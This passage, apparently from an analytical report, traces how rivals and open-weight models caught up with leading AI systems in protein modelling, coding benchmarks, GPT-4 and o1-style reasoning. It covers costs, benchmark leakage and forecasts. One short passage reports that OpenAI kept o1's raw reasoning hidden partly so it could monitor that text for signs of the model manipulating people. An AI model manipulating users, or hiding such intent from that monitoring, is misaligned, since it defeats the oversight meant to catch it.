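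The strongest claim to have caught up came five months later, in July 2026, when Aureka released OpenDDE with its code and trained parameters. Aureka says in its summary that the model reaches "IsoDDE-level" accuracy, but in its analysis of antibody predictions it says only that OpenDDE narrows the gap to IsoDDE. Aureka could not run IsoDDE, so it relied on Isomorphic's published scores. It also says that it did not optimize OpenDDE for predicting how small molecules bind or how strongly, the two areas where IsoDDE's reported gains matter most for ordinary drugs. OpenDDE therefore nearly matches IsoDDE on antibodies, but the rest of IsoDDE's lead remains untested.

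*Introducing IsoDDE, ready or not* points out that other researchers cannot verify IsoDDE's scores without access to the system. A scientist quoted by Patsnap Synapse adds that Isomorphic did not explain how it separated its training data from its test data for binding strength. A model can easily score too well on such tests if similar molecules appear in both. Other companies, including Chai Discovery with Chai-2, now keep their best systems closed too, so one of them may already have matched IsoDDE without outsiders being able to tell.

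DeepMind no longer leads the field, though its releases did more than any copy to spread the capability. Google has broken up the AlphaFold team and moved some of its members to work on its Gemini models, according to Engadget's *Google shuts down its Nobel-prize winning AlphaFold project*. The blind contests continue, and at CASP17 in Rome in late 2026, a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin came first in several categories, including complexes with antibodies. The team's system combines several prediction programs to generate many candidate structures and picks the best, according to Mao and Yang (2026) in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*. Such contests can measure a closed system fairly, but only if its developer enters it.

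### Why followers could move quickly

DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that then held about 170,000 measured structures, most of them from academic groups. Every rival could download the same data. Public databases also matter when a model makes a prediction. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested general-purpose coding agents on protein structure prediction and found that they did reasonably well with access to sequence and structure databases, but much worse without it.

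CASP gave rival laboratories a clear target, and they learned on the same day as everyone else that DeepMind had reached it. AlQuraishi thought this changed the nature of the problem, because before AlphaFold 2 nobody knew whether a solution was possible, and afterwards the remaining work was mostly engineering. DeepMind also presented its main ideas to its closest competitors at the contest, months before it published a paper. It could choose how much to reveal, but the outline it gave was enough for Baker's laboratory to work from.

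The computing was cheap by the standards of language models. The Oxford post estimated that repeating AlphaFold 2's final training run would cost $25,000 to $200,000 in the cloud, though the experiments leading up to it probably cost several million. Cottier estimated that GPT-3's final run cost $12 million. Costs have since risen. Aureka used about 414,000 chip-hours to train OpenDDE, which would cost roughly $830,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. A small company could still afford this, but few university laboratories could pay for it from an ordinary grant.

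Public data may no longer be enough for rivals to keep up. In 2020 AlQuraishi warned that data on how proteins bind small molecules were much poorer, and that companies kept much of the data private. He expected some of the resulting work to be "entirely locked up from view", as IsoDDE is. Researchers disagree about whether private data explain its lead. Diego del Alamo, a structural biologist at Takeda Pharmaceuticals, noted that Isomorphic had tried hard to get drug companies' structures, so outsiders can't tell how much they helped. Gabriele Corso, who co-developed Boltz-2, thinks private data were not essential, because his own team is still making gains with public data. He called IsoDDE "a new baseline to match", but didn't say when he expected that to happen. He will be proved right if an open model trained only on public data reaches IsoDDE's scores on unfamiliar small molecules.

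## Programs that write code, 2021 to 2026

Training data are a much smaller obstacle in programming than in drug design. Programmers have put millions of projects online, and a computer can often check within seconds whether a new program works. Both help a developer catch up. But with so much code online, a model may have seen the answers to a public test during training, which makes its results harder to interpret.

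### Scoring a program by running it

In July 2021 OpenAI introduced Codex, a GPT model that it had trained further on Python code from 54 million public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) presented HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short problems for measuring Codex. Each problem gives the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do. The model writes the rest, and its answer counts only if it passes every test for that problem, 7.7 on average. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many published ones.

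A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the score depends on how many attempts it gets. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it for one problem, the testers generate n attempts, count the c correct ones, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all groups of k attempts that contain no correct answer. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at a problem and gets 2 right. Its pass@1 is 20%. There are 120 ways to choose 3 attempts out of 10, and 56 ways to choose 3 out of the 8 wrong ones, so its pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. The benchmark score is the average pass@k over all problems. Chen and colleagues generated 200 attempts per problem to keep the estimate stable.

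Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts, while GPT-3 solved none. The 70.2% is less useful in practice, because a programmer would need tests to tell which of the 100 attempts is right. OpenAI also tuned a version of Codex on correct, self-contained functions, which solved 37.7% with one attempt.

### Open-weight models on HumanEval

In March 2022, the software company Salesforce released the first open-weight model to match the standard Codex. *CodeGen* (Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the largest model solved 29.3% of the 164 problems with one attempt at each, which is less than one problem more than Codex. The paper also lists OpenAI's newer Codex models at up to 47.0%.

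The next two followers came in 2023. *StarCoder* (2023) describes an open-weight model from the BigCode research project that scored 33.6%, just above the 33.5% of the first model behind GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot. Three months later Meta released Code Llama, whose best version at the time scored a reported 53.7% (Rozière, Gehring and colleagues, *Code Llama*, 2023).

| Open-weight model | Published | HumanEval, one attempt | First model at that level | Lag |
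|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen | March 2022 | 29.3% | Codex, tuned version, July 2021 | 8 months |
| StarCoder | May 2023 | 33.6% | Codex, tuned version, July 2021 | 22 months |
| Code Llama | August 2023 | 53.7% | GPT-4, March 2023 | 5 months |

The lags don't shrink steadily. StarCoder's lag is the longest, although its training took only about 320,000 chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that is roughly $640,000, about a twentieth of Cottier's estimate for GPT-3's final training run, so computing costs alone are unlikely to explain the delay.

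GPT-4 scored 67.0% on HumanEval. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (November 2023) lists a version of Meta's Code Llama fine-tuned by Phind at 69.5%, so an open-weight model had passed GPT-4's published score within eight months of GPT-4's release. Meta's own 70-billion-parameter version reached 67.8% in January 2024. But HumanEval covers only short Python functions, and according to the survey, different papers report different scores for the same model.

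Copies of the test had also spread online by then. When the BigCode researchers prepared StarCoder's training data, they searched for files with questions or answers from HumanEval and four other benchmarks, and removed 558 in Python alone. A developer that skipped this step would have trained its model on some of the answers.

### Repairing real software

Most programming work involves changing large programs that other people wrote. *SWE-bench* (October 2023) introduced a test of this, with 2,294 problems from 12 public Python projects. Each problem starts from an issue, a written report of a bug or missing feature that the project's programmers later dealt with. The model gets the issue and the code from before they did so, and has to change the code to resolve the issue.

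A computer then runs two sets of tests that the model can't see. The tests in the first set fail on the old code and should pass once the model has repaired it. The second set checks that everything else still works. The best model in the original paper, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems.

On March 12, 2024, the start-up Cognition announced a much higher score of 13.86% for its product Devin, as Wu (2024) reported in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*. Devin is an agent, a system in which a language model sees the result of each action before it chooses the next. It could spend up to 45 minutes on each issue, looking through the project, editing files, running the code and correcting its mistakes. To save time, Cognition tested it on 570 randomly chosen problems, and it solved 79. Outsiders had to join a waiting list to use it. In its *SWE-bench technical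 report* (2024), Cognition expected more results from agents but gave no date or score that could be checked.

Three weeks later, on April 2, Princeton researchers from the group behind SWE-bench released SWE-agent with its full code, according to noze's *SWE-agent*. The Decoder's *Open-source AI agent SWE-agent nips at the heels of Cognition AI* gives its score as 12.29%, about a point and a half below Devin's. Strictly speaking, that isn't a match, but Devin was tested on only 570 problems, which gives its score a margin of error of nearly three points either way, so the test could not show which was better. The Princeton group knew the benchmark better than anyone, and it had probably started work before Cognition's announcement, since three weeks is so short.

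*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024), which followed in May, shows how much of the gain came from the software around the model. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo solved 1.31% of the problems when a search program picked out files and the model had to write the whole repair in one go. The same model solved 12.47% when Yang and colleagues gave it a few simple commands for searching and editing, showed it at most 100 lines of a file at a time, and rejected any edit that broke the rules of Python. On a subset of 300 problems, it solved 18.0% with these tools and 11.0% with an ordinary command line.

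A rival can copy software like SWE-agent much faster than it can train a new model, but SWE-agent still depended on a closed model from OpenAI. Yang and colleagues also tried open-weight models, including Meta's Llama 3, but the models performed poorly. Many could not take in enough text at once to follow a long repair.

### Open-weight models reach 80%

Some SWE-bench problems were unfair or impossible. In August 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 problems that software engineers had selected after reviewing 1,699. It became the usual test of coding agents, and developers reported their scores on it when they released new models.

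Claude Opus 4.5 came out on November 24, 2025, according to Trilogy AI's *[News Brief] Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.5*. In the model's system card, Anthropic reports a score of 80.9%, averaged over five runs, compared with 77.9% for the best rival listed there. The Shanghai company MiniMax released its open-weight model M2.5 on February 12, 2026, and reports a score of 80.2%. Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach that level, so the lag was 80 days. The remaining gap of 0.7 points amounts to three or four problems out of 500. Opus 4.5's score changed by 0.3 points when Anthropic let it reason at length before answering.

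Each company had tested its own model with its own software. The SWE-bench team then ran both models in the same simple agent. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, lists Opus 4.5 at 76.8% and M2.5 at 75.8%, with three other Chinese models between 70.8% and 72.8%. Both models scored lower than in their makers' tests, but the gap between them hardly changed, so M2.5's near-tie was not due to a favorable set-up. M2.5 also scored slightly higher than Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 75.6%.

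OpenHands, an outside user, was a little more reserved. Its *MiniMax M2.5* (2026) praised the model as the first open-weight one to come close to Claude for coding, but the headline compared M2.5 with Sonnet, Anthropic's cheaper model, rather than Opus.

### Why automatic checking helps followers

A computer that can check an answer can also help produce training data. Rozière and colleagues used this approach in 2023 for the version of Code Llama that follows instructions. They had a language model write 62,000 questions in the style of a job interview, then removed duplicates, which left about 52,000. A small version of Code Llama wrote tests and ten solutions for each question, and the researchers ran the solutions and kept the first one that passed. This gave them about 14,000 questions with working answers, without paying programmers to write any.

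This data was only one part of the training mix. After training on this mix, the largest model's HumanEval score rose from 57.3% to 67.8%, but the 34-billion-parameter model's score fell from 48.8% to 41.5%.

Developers now use the same idea on a much larger scale, through reinforcement learning. The model tries to complete a task, a program checks the result, and the training process makes the steps that led to success more likely. The task and its checker are together called an environment. A coding environment can consist of a copy of a software project, an issue, and the tests that came with the real repair, which is also how SWE-bench works. GitHub therefore supplies material for training tasks as well as test problems. MiniMax says it trained M2.5 in hundreds of thousands of environments.

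Followers don't have to build all of these environments themselves. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, describes a market in which the leading American laboratories pay very high prices for new environments, and other developers, often Chinese, later buy them at a steep discount. He thinks that people who attribute Chinese progress mainly to distillation, or training on a rival's outputs, overlook this trade. If he is right, a leader's spending on training data makes catching up cheaper for everyone else, much as published code did for those who copied GPT-3.

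### Leaked answers and flawed tests

Public code makes training easy, but it also contains the fixes for the problems in SWE-bench. On February 23, 2026, eleven days after M2.5's release, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and asked other developers to stop too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

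The first is leaked answers. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every problem, over as many as 15 rounds. All three, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, could reproduce the original repair or exact wording for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only the problem's identification number. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of these, the tests required a new setting that the issue did not make explicit, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software version that introduced that setting.

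The second reason is faulty tests. OpenAI picked the 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required a particular function name that wasn't in the issue, and others checked for features that the issue didn't include. Cognition had noticed the same weakness in the original SWE-bench two years earlier, in a problem that an agent could pass only by guessing an error message's exact wording.

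Faulty tests can make the gap between rivals look too small. About 82 of the 500 problems had serious faults, so a model that failed all those and solved the rest would score about 84%. A leader at 81% therefore has little room to improve, while followers can still narrow the gap. OpenAI notes that the best score had risen by only six points in six months.

Other researchers had found similar problems. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), a manual check of successful repairs found that 32.67% had the solution in the text of the issue or its comments, which makes a problem easier even if the model hasn't memorized it. In another experiment, models could name the right file up to 76% of the time for benchmark problems, but only up to 53% for problems from elsewhere.

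Developers try to filter test material out of their training data, but it's hard to catch everything. Anthropic removed documents that overlapped too closely with a benchmark, yet its system card describes a mathematics question whose answer Opus 4.5 had probably memorized. The question asked for the sum of a fraction's numerator and denominator. The model's working led to a fraction with a sum of 60,671, but it then gave the correct answer, 237.

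None of this shows that the scores understate how far M2.5 was behind Opus 4.5. OpenAI tested only closed models for leaked answers, and Opus 4.5 was one of those that had memorized them. If both scores are too high by a similar amount, the gap between them is about right. Lambert suspects that the leading Chinese developers focus on benchmarks slightly more than the American ones, but he calls it naive to explain their results by that alone.

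### Results on newer tests

A better check is to compare the same developers on tests that are newer or harder to memorize. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, from the company Scale AI, after finding fewer leaks there and no model that could reproduce a complete repair from memory. Opus 4.5 scored 52.0% on it, which leaves both leaders and followers more room to improve, though the lower score mostly reflects harder problems.

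Other developers changed their practice too. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which introduces another coding benchmark, notes that Anthropic screened its SWE-bench results for Claude Opus 4.7 and left out problems that showed signs of memorization. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* gives its main coding result on a newer test, Frontier-Bench. *SWE Atlas* also compares models' successful answers to its own problems with the original code. The overlap in added lines averaged about half for Claude Opus 4.6 and about a third for GPT-5.4. This is too little for word-for-word copying, but the paper does not rule out leaks.

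Open-weight models have also caught up on newer tests, but more slowly. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) combined four recent benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.1 and a software repair test called DeepSWE, and ran most of the tests themselves. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, passed GPT-5.2 after six. On SWE-bench Verified, M2.5 had come within a point of Opus 4.5 in 80 days, a little over half the time Kimi K2.6 needed. Leaks and tuning may explain part of that difference. The newer set's web research and banking tasks may also contribute, as may the stricter standard of passing Opus 4.5 rather than coming within a point of it.

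Newer tests soon become a less reliable measure of ability if they are public, because a developer can build training environments that closely resemble them. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their four benchmarks, but they still preferred Fable for their daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic supplies with it. Lambert expects open-weight models to struggle more as the leading laboratories move on to accounting, law and health care, where tasks are harder to evaluate and much less data is public.

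## Matching GPT-4, 2023 to 2024

An open-weight model passed GPT-4's published score on short coding problems within eight months. But across a wider range of tests, closed rivals took about a year to catch up with GPT-4, and open-weight models took 15 or 16 months.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the model answered 86.4% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic and professional subjects. The best language model from any other developer had scored 70.7%. GPT-4 also scored 92.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, though OpenAI had trained it on some of that benchmark's practice material. On a simulated bar exam, it scored around the top 10% of test takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, had scored in the bottom 10%. It was much weaker at competitive programming, where its rating on the website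 Codeforces put it in the bottom 5%.

OpenAI disclosed far less about GPT-4 than it had about GPT-3. It withheld the model's size, architecture, training data, hardware, amount of computing and training method, citing competition and safety. But it did reveal that it could predict the results of a large training run. It fitted a curve to the results of models that used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing, and used the curve to forecast accurately how well GPT-4 would predict text. A rival that can do the same has a good idea of what an expensive run will achieve before paying for it.

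### Two opposed views of the competition

In early April 2023 Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated an internal memo arguing that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat", or lasting advantage over competitors. Fortune (2023) identified him as the author. The memo leaked a month later, and Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it in full in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, but said they disagreed with it.

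Sernau expected free models to overtake both companies. He pointed to the weeks after the weights of LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, leaked in March. Volunteers got LLaMA running on laptops and trained it to hold conversations, in some cases for about $100. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. A full update to a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights involves about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA can replace that update with the product of two narrow tables, one of 4,096 by 8 and one of 8 by 4,096, which together contain about 66,000 numbers, 256 times fewer.

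Sernau thought Google's models had only "a slight edge in terms of quality". He cited a test in which people compared ChatGPT with Koala, a small free model, and more than half the time preferred Koala or had no preference. Benchmarks showed a larger gap. Cloutier and colleagues later combined four tests from that period into a scale on which the best model scores 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from the family behind ChatGPT, scored 75.7, and Meta's Llama 2, a larger and newer model than most of those in the memo, scored 39.9.

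OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took nearly the opposite view when he visited India in June 2023. The investor Rajan Anandan asked him how an Indian start-up could build a model like OpenAI's. Outlook Business' *5 Major Shifts In AI Landscape Since Sam Altman's Last Visit To India* describes the question as about a small team with $10 million. According to Zee News, Altman replied that it was "totally hopeless to compete with us on training foundation models", but that they should try anyway. Storyboard18 reported that in February 2025 he said people had perhaps taken the remark out of context, and that he still thought it expensive to stay at the frontier of initial training.

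Both men overlooked the possibility that a very large company, rather than a small team or a group of volunteers, would release the best-known open-weight model to match GPT-4.

### Forecasts on record

Neither Sernau nor Altman gave a date, but the forecasting site Metaculus set one in *Will a large language model (LLM) that is at least as capable…* (2023). The question opened on September 28, 2023, and its 108 forecasters estimated the chance that a model at least as capable as the original GPT-4 would be widely available for download before January 1, 2025. The question resolved Yes on July 23, 2024, more than five months before the deadline.

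That result doesn't show whether the forecasters were surprised. The published forecast of 99%, with a range of 92% to 99.9%, is the final one, and forecasters could revise their estimates as new models came out. A prior estimate would have to come from the autumn of 2023. A similar Metaculus question, *Will there be an open-source LLM…*, gave open models until the end of 2026 to match GPT-4, almost two and a half years more than they needed. The deadline suggests that its author thought the match could take that long, but it doesn't show how likely the author thought that was.

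In another question on Metaculus, NMorrison (2023) asked when a different model would take first place from GPT-4 in a ranking based on people's votes between pairs of answers. The last median forecast was April 19, 2024. GPT-4 lost first place on March 26, three weeks after Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. The forecast was only 24 days too late, but the forecasters had probably already seen Claude 3 Opus when they made it.

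Better evidence that forecasters underestimated open models comes from the end of 2024, when the frontier was well beyond the original GPT-4. RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) had asked on Metaculus whether an open model would be at the frontier at the start of several years. Around late December 2024, the forecast for January 1, 2025 was 15%, and the answer was Yes. Still, events with a 15% chance should happen about one time in seven, so one such miss proves little.

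One published prediction from this period did well. *The most advanced closed models will continue to outperform the most advanced open models* quotes a Forbes piece in which the investor Rob Toews predicted that the best closed models would stay meaningfully ahead of the best open ones in 2024. The French company Mistral had promised an open model of GPT-4's level that year, and Toews expected it to arrive more than a year after GPT-4. Mistral published the weights of Mistral Large 2 for non-commercial use on July 24, 2024, 16 months after GPT-4's release. At the end of the year, OpenAI's o1 was about eight ECI points ahead of the best open-weight model, DeepSeek-V3.

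### Who caught up, and when

Four companies released rivals to GPT-4 within about three weeks in early 2024, all without open weights. Willison (2024), in *The GPT-4 barrier has finally been broken*, lists Google's Gemini 1.5 (February 15), Mistral Large (February 26), Claude 3 Opus (March 4) and Inflection-2.5 (March 7). A month earlier, GPT-4 had had no serious competitor. Willison did not think all four beat GPT-4, but people who evaluated models closely were calling Claude 3 Opus the first to clearly do so.

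Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on July 23, 2024. It scored 88.6% on MMLU and 96.9% on ARC, a test of school science questions, compared with GPT-4's 86.4% and 96.3%, according to the prediction market *Will Meta release an open source language model that outperforms GPT-4*. The MMLU lead is less certain than it looks, because Llama could reason step by step before answering, while GPT-4 was shown five worked examples. The market was also supposed to compare scores on a third benchmark, HellaSwag, but Meta had not reported one, probably because the answers had leaked into the training data. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* also finds that Llama took more than a year to match GPT-4 on a separate test, WeirdML.

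Matching GPT-4's score on MMLU would not have been convincing evidence, on its own, that a model was as capable as GPT-4. A participant in *Will any open-source model achieve GPT-4 level performance on MMLU through 2024?* pointed out that a model with only 13 billion parameters had already reached that score because its training data contained test material.

The table shows the matches on a broader scale. Its scores and computing estimates are from Epoch AI. "Operations" are the individual calculations performed during training.

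| Model | Released | Months after GPT-4 | ECI | Training operations (trillion trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | March 2023 | – | 122.1 | 21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024 version) | February 2024 | 11 | 126.2 | no estimate |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 12 | 126.8 | no estimate |
| Qwen2-72B, open-weight | June 2024 | 15 | 125.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B, open-weight | June 2024 | 15 | 122.9 | 2.1 |
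| Llama 3.1 405B, open-weight | July 2024 | 16 | 128.1 | 38 |

By these scores, Qwen2-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, passed GPT-4 more than six weeks before Llama did. Gemma's 0.8-point lead is too small to mean much.

### From 71 days to two years

Published figures for this lag vary widely, partly because they use different starting dates. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it, which puts the end of training in August 2022. Claude 3 Opus was released about 19 months after that date and Llama 3.1 405B more than 23 months after it. These intervals overstate how long the rival developers needed, because they too finished training their models before release.

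The measured lag also depends on which version of GPT-4 a rival has to match. OpenAI kept replacing GPT-4 with newer versions, including GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 and GPT-4o in May 2024. The prediction market *Will an open source model beat GPT-4 in 2024?* used the November version as its threshold. If Llama 3.1 matched that version, the lag was less than nine months.

Lag at release is measured from the date when any model first reached the follower's score. Llama scored 128.1, well above the original GPT-4. The first earlier model in Epoch AI's table to reach that level was GPT-4o, with 128.4, which makes the lag only 71 days. GPT-4 Turbo has no score in the table and may have reached that level sooner. Although Llama matched GPT-4 late, by this measure it was close behind the frontier of July 2024.

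Cloutier and colleagues found a larger gap with their own four tests. Llama scored 86 and GPT-4o scored 95.5. Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-72B came close to GPT-4o, but they count DeepSeek-V3 as the model that matched it. DeepSeek-V3 scored 94.1 in December, seven months after GPT-4o's release. On this scale, Llama 3.1 was the first open-weight model to pass even GPT-3.5 Turbo.

In November 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models lagged by about one year. Ben Cottier, who had earlier studied the spread of GPT-3, led the work. One of its examples, TIME reported, was the 16 months between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B. Cottier and his colleagues saw the delay as a chance for governments to study new abilities before they appeared in models anyone could download. By October 2025 the average lag had fallen to about three months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

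### Chips, staff and published methods

Meta matched GPT-4 with Llama 3.1 405B, which it trained using about 1.8 times as much computing as Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had used for GPT-4. Meta's chip purchases made this possible. It planned to have computing power equal to almost 600,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips by the end of 2024, according to a comment in *Will Meta release an open source language model that outperforms GPT-4*. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a realistic rate for an H100, that many chips could in principle complete Llama's final training run in under two days.

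Toews had doubted that Meta would keep giving away such expensive models. Llama 2 had reportedly cost about $20 million, and he thought Meta was unlikely to spend anything near the $2 billion that some observers expected GPT-5 to cost. But matching GPT-4 was much cheaper than that. At the same chip speed and a rental price of $2 an hour, Llama 3.1's final run would have cost about $53 million. TIME also reported Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, explaining that his company did not make its money by selling access to models, so it had less to lose than OpenAI did by publishing the weights.

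People also carried knowledge between companies. Sernau wrote that researchers were leaving Google so regularly that it should assume its competitors knew everything it knew. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic, and several of Meta's language model researchers had left to start or join Mistral. None of this shows how many months a departure saved a rival, but Cottier had found that experienced staff were one of the main things followers were short of.

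GPT-4's design didn't stay secret for long either. By the end of 2023, Toews was treating its "mixture of experts" architecture, in which only some parts of the network work on each piece of text, as common knowledge. He argued that OpenAI took a much bigger risk by trying this at large scale than Mistral did by following several months later.

Rivals could also read about how best to spend a computing budget. The number of operations needed to train a model is roughly

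$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of words or word fragments in the training data. With a fixed budget, a model twice as large can train on only half as much text. OpenAI researchers had published a scaling law in 2020 that favored large models. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla paper showed that developers should use smaller models and more text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, calculate that this change alone cuts the computing needed for a given result by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models.

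### How a smaller budget became enough

Chinchilla was one of many improvements. To measure their combined effect, Ho and colleagues collected results for 231 language models on standard collections of text. They fitted a scaling law in which better methods act like extra parameters and extra data, and the benefit grows every year. They found that the computing needed for a fixed result halved about every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of roughly 5 to 14 months. If $C_0$ is the original requirement and $t$ the number of months since, the new requirement is

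$$C(t)=C_0\times 2^{-t/8.4}$$

GPT-4 is a useful example because Altman's answer in India was about a team with $10 million. Suppose we start from August 2022, when GPT-4's training ended, and from the 21 trillion trillion operations it used. An H100 at the rate above does 1.44 million trillion operations an hour, and we assume its rental price stays at $2 an hour. Cottier's estimates for GPT-3 suggest that a project's total computing, including trial and error, costs about four times as much as the final run.

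| Date | Operations needed (trillion trillion) | Final run | All computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | 21 | $29 million | $117 million |
| June 2023, Altman's visit | 9.2 | $13 million | $51 million |
| June 2024 | 3.4 | $4.8 million | $19 million |
| February 2025 | 1.8 | $2.5 million | $9.8 million |

On these assumptions, Altman was right in 2023, and a team with $10 million could afford the computing, but not the salaries, for a GPT-4-level model by early 2025. By then the best models were better than GPT-4. The date is very uncertain. It would be early 2024 with a halving time of 5 months, and autumn 2026 with a halving time of 14 months.

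Alibaba used about 3.0 trillion trillion operations to train Qwen2-72B, close to the 3.4 trillion trillion projected for June 2024. But this is a single case, and better post-training, which Ho and colleagues left out, also raises a model's ECI score. Some followers may also have trained their models on GPT-4's outputs.

Other estimates of the average rate are similar. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rounds it to a threefold improvement a year and adds that cheaper hardware lowers costs further. Ho and colleagues estimated a somewhat faster rate in their 2025 paper on combining benchmarks.

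A steady average may still mislead, because a few large changes may account for most of the gains. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the gains at 2023 scale, measured logarithmically, to the switch from older networks to the transformer, the design behind every GPT model. Most of the rest came from Chinchilla's way of balancing model size and data. OpenAI already had the transformer, so followers could not gain on GPT-4 by adopting it.

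The gains are also greater for larger training runs. In the same experiments, all the improvements together reduced the computing needed for very small models by a factor of only about eight. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) likewise describes past progress as heavily favoring large runs. Alibaba could benefit from better methods because it could afford millions of dollars' worth of computing, whereas a university group with a few chips would have gained much less.

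## Matching the first reasoning models, 2024 to 2025

By the middle of 2024 several companies had a model as good as GPT-4. OpenAI moved ahead again on September 12 with o1, a model that works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. OpenAI did not explain in detail how it had trained o1, and it hid the steps from users. Even so, 130 days later the Chinese company DeepSeek published an open-weight model with about the same mathematics score, along with its training method.

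### What was new about o1

Earlier models could also write out their working if a user asked. OpenAI trained o1 to do this well using reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that developers also use for coding agents. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the model learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and try a different approach when the first one failed. Its accuracy rose steadily with more training and with more time to work on each question.

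OpenAI tested o1 on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong American high-school students, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard questions in biology, physics and chemistry. With one attempt per question, the older GPT-4o solved 9.3% of the AIME questions, an early version of o1 called o1-preview solved 44.6%, and the full o1 solved 74.4%. On GPQA Diamond the three models scored 50.6%, 73.3% and 77.3%. The gains were largest on questions that take a lot of calculation. o1 beat GPT-4o by 33 points on the physics questions but by only eight on the biology questions.

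OpenAI released only o1-preview at first. Users saw a summary of the model's reasoning, which OpenAI calls a chain of thought, but not the original text. OpenAI wanted to be able to monitor that text for signs that a model was manipulating people, and thought this would work only if it did not train the model to make the text presentable. Its other reasons for hiding the text included "competitive advantage".

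### How long people expected the lead to last

In October, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's lead over other laboratories had mostly disappeared, but that it kept an edge in reasoning "for the moment". In a November forum discussion, *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* (2024), the original poster said they had thought Chinese companies were at least a year behind. A commenter was not surprised by DeepSeek's progress and advised readers to expect a partial Chinese replication of any major Western result within 6 to 12 months.

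Both wrote after DeepSeek had announced its first reasoning model, so neither view counts as a prior estimate. If we apply the commenter's rule to o1-preview anyway, the earliest date is March 12, 2025, and DeepSeek-R1 came out 51 days before that. But the commenter also cited press reports that OpenAI had invented the method in the summer of 2023, about a year and a half before R1 came out.

### The followers

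DeepSeek put R1-Lite-Preview online on November 20, 69 days after o1-preview. DeepSeek (2024) said the model matched o1-preview on two mathematics benchmarks and promised to release open models soon. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek let users read the model's reasoning. One participant in the forum discussion found the model as good as o1-preview at school competition mathematics, but worse than even the original GPT-4 at understanding a short story.

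A week later Alibaba released QwQ, an open-weight model that Willison called "clearly inspired by" OpenAI's work on o1 (*QwQ*, 2024). It was a 20-gigabyte download, small enough for a good home computer. Google had a closed rival to o1 by December 20, according to Business Insider's *OpenAI launched its best new AI model in September* (2024).

DeepSeek released the weights of R1 on January 20, 2025. It also released R1-Zero, an experimental model it had trained first. The table gives scores for one attempt per question. R1-Lite-Preview's score comes from *Reasoning Revealed*, and the other followers' scores come from a revised version of DeepSeek's paper on R1 (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

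| Model | Date | Days after o1-preview | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 12, 2024 | 0 | 44.6% | 73.3% |
| R1-Lite-Preview | November 20, 2024 | 69 | 52.5% | – |
| QwQ preview, open-weight | November 27, 2024 | 76 | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| o1, December version | December 17, 2024 | 96 | 79.2% | 75.7% |
| R1-Zero, open-weight | January 20, 2025 | 130 | 77.9% | 75.8% |
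| R1, open-weight | January 20, 2025 | 130 | 79.8% | 71.5% |

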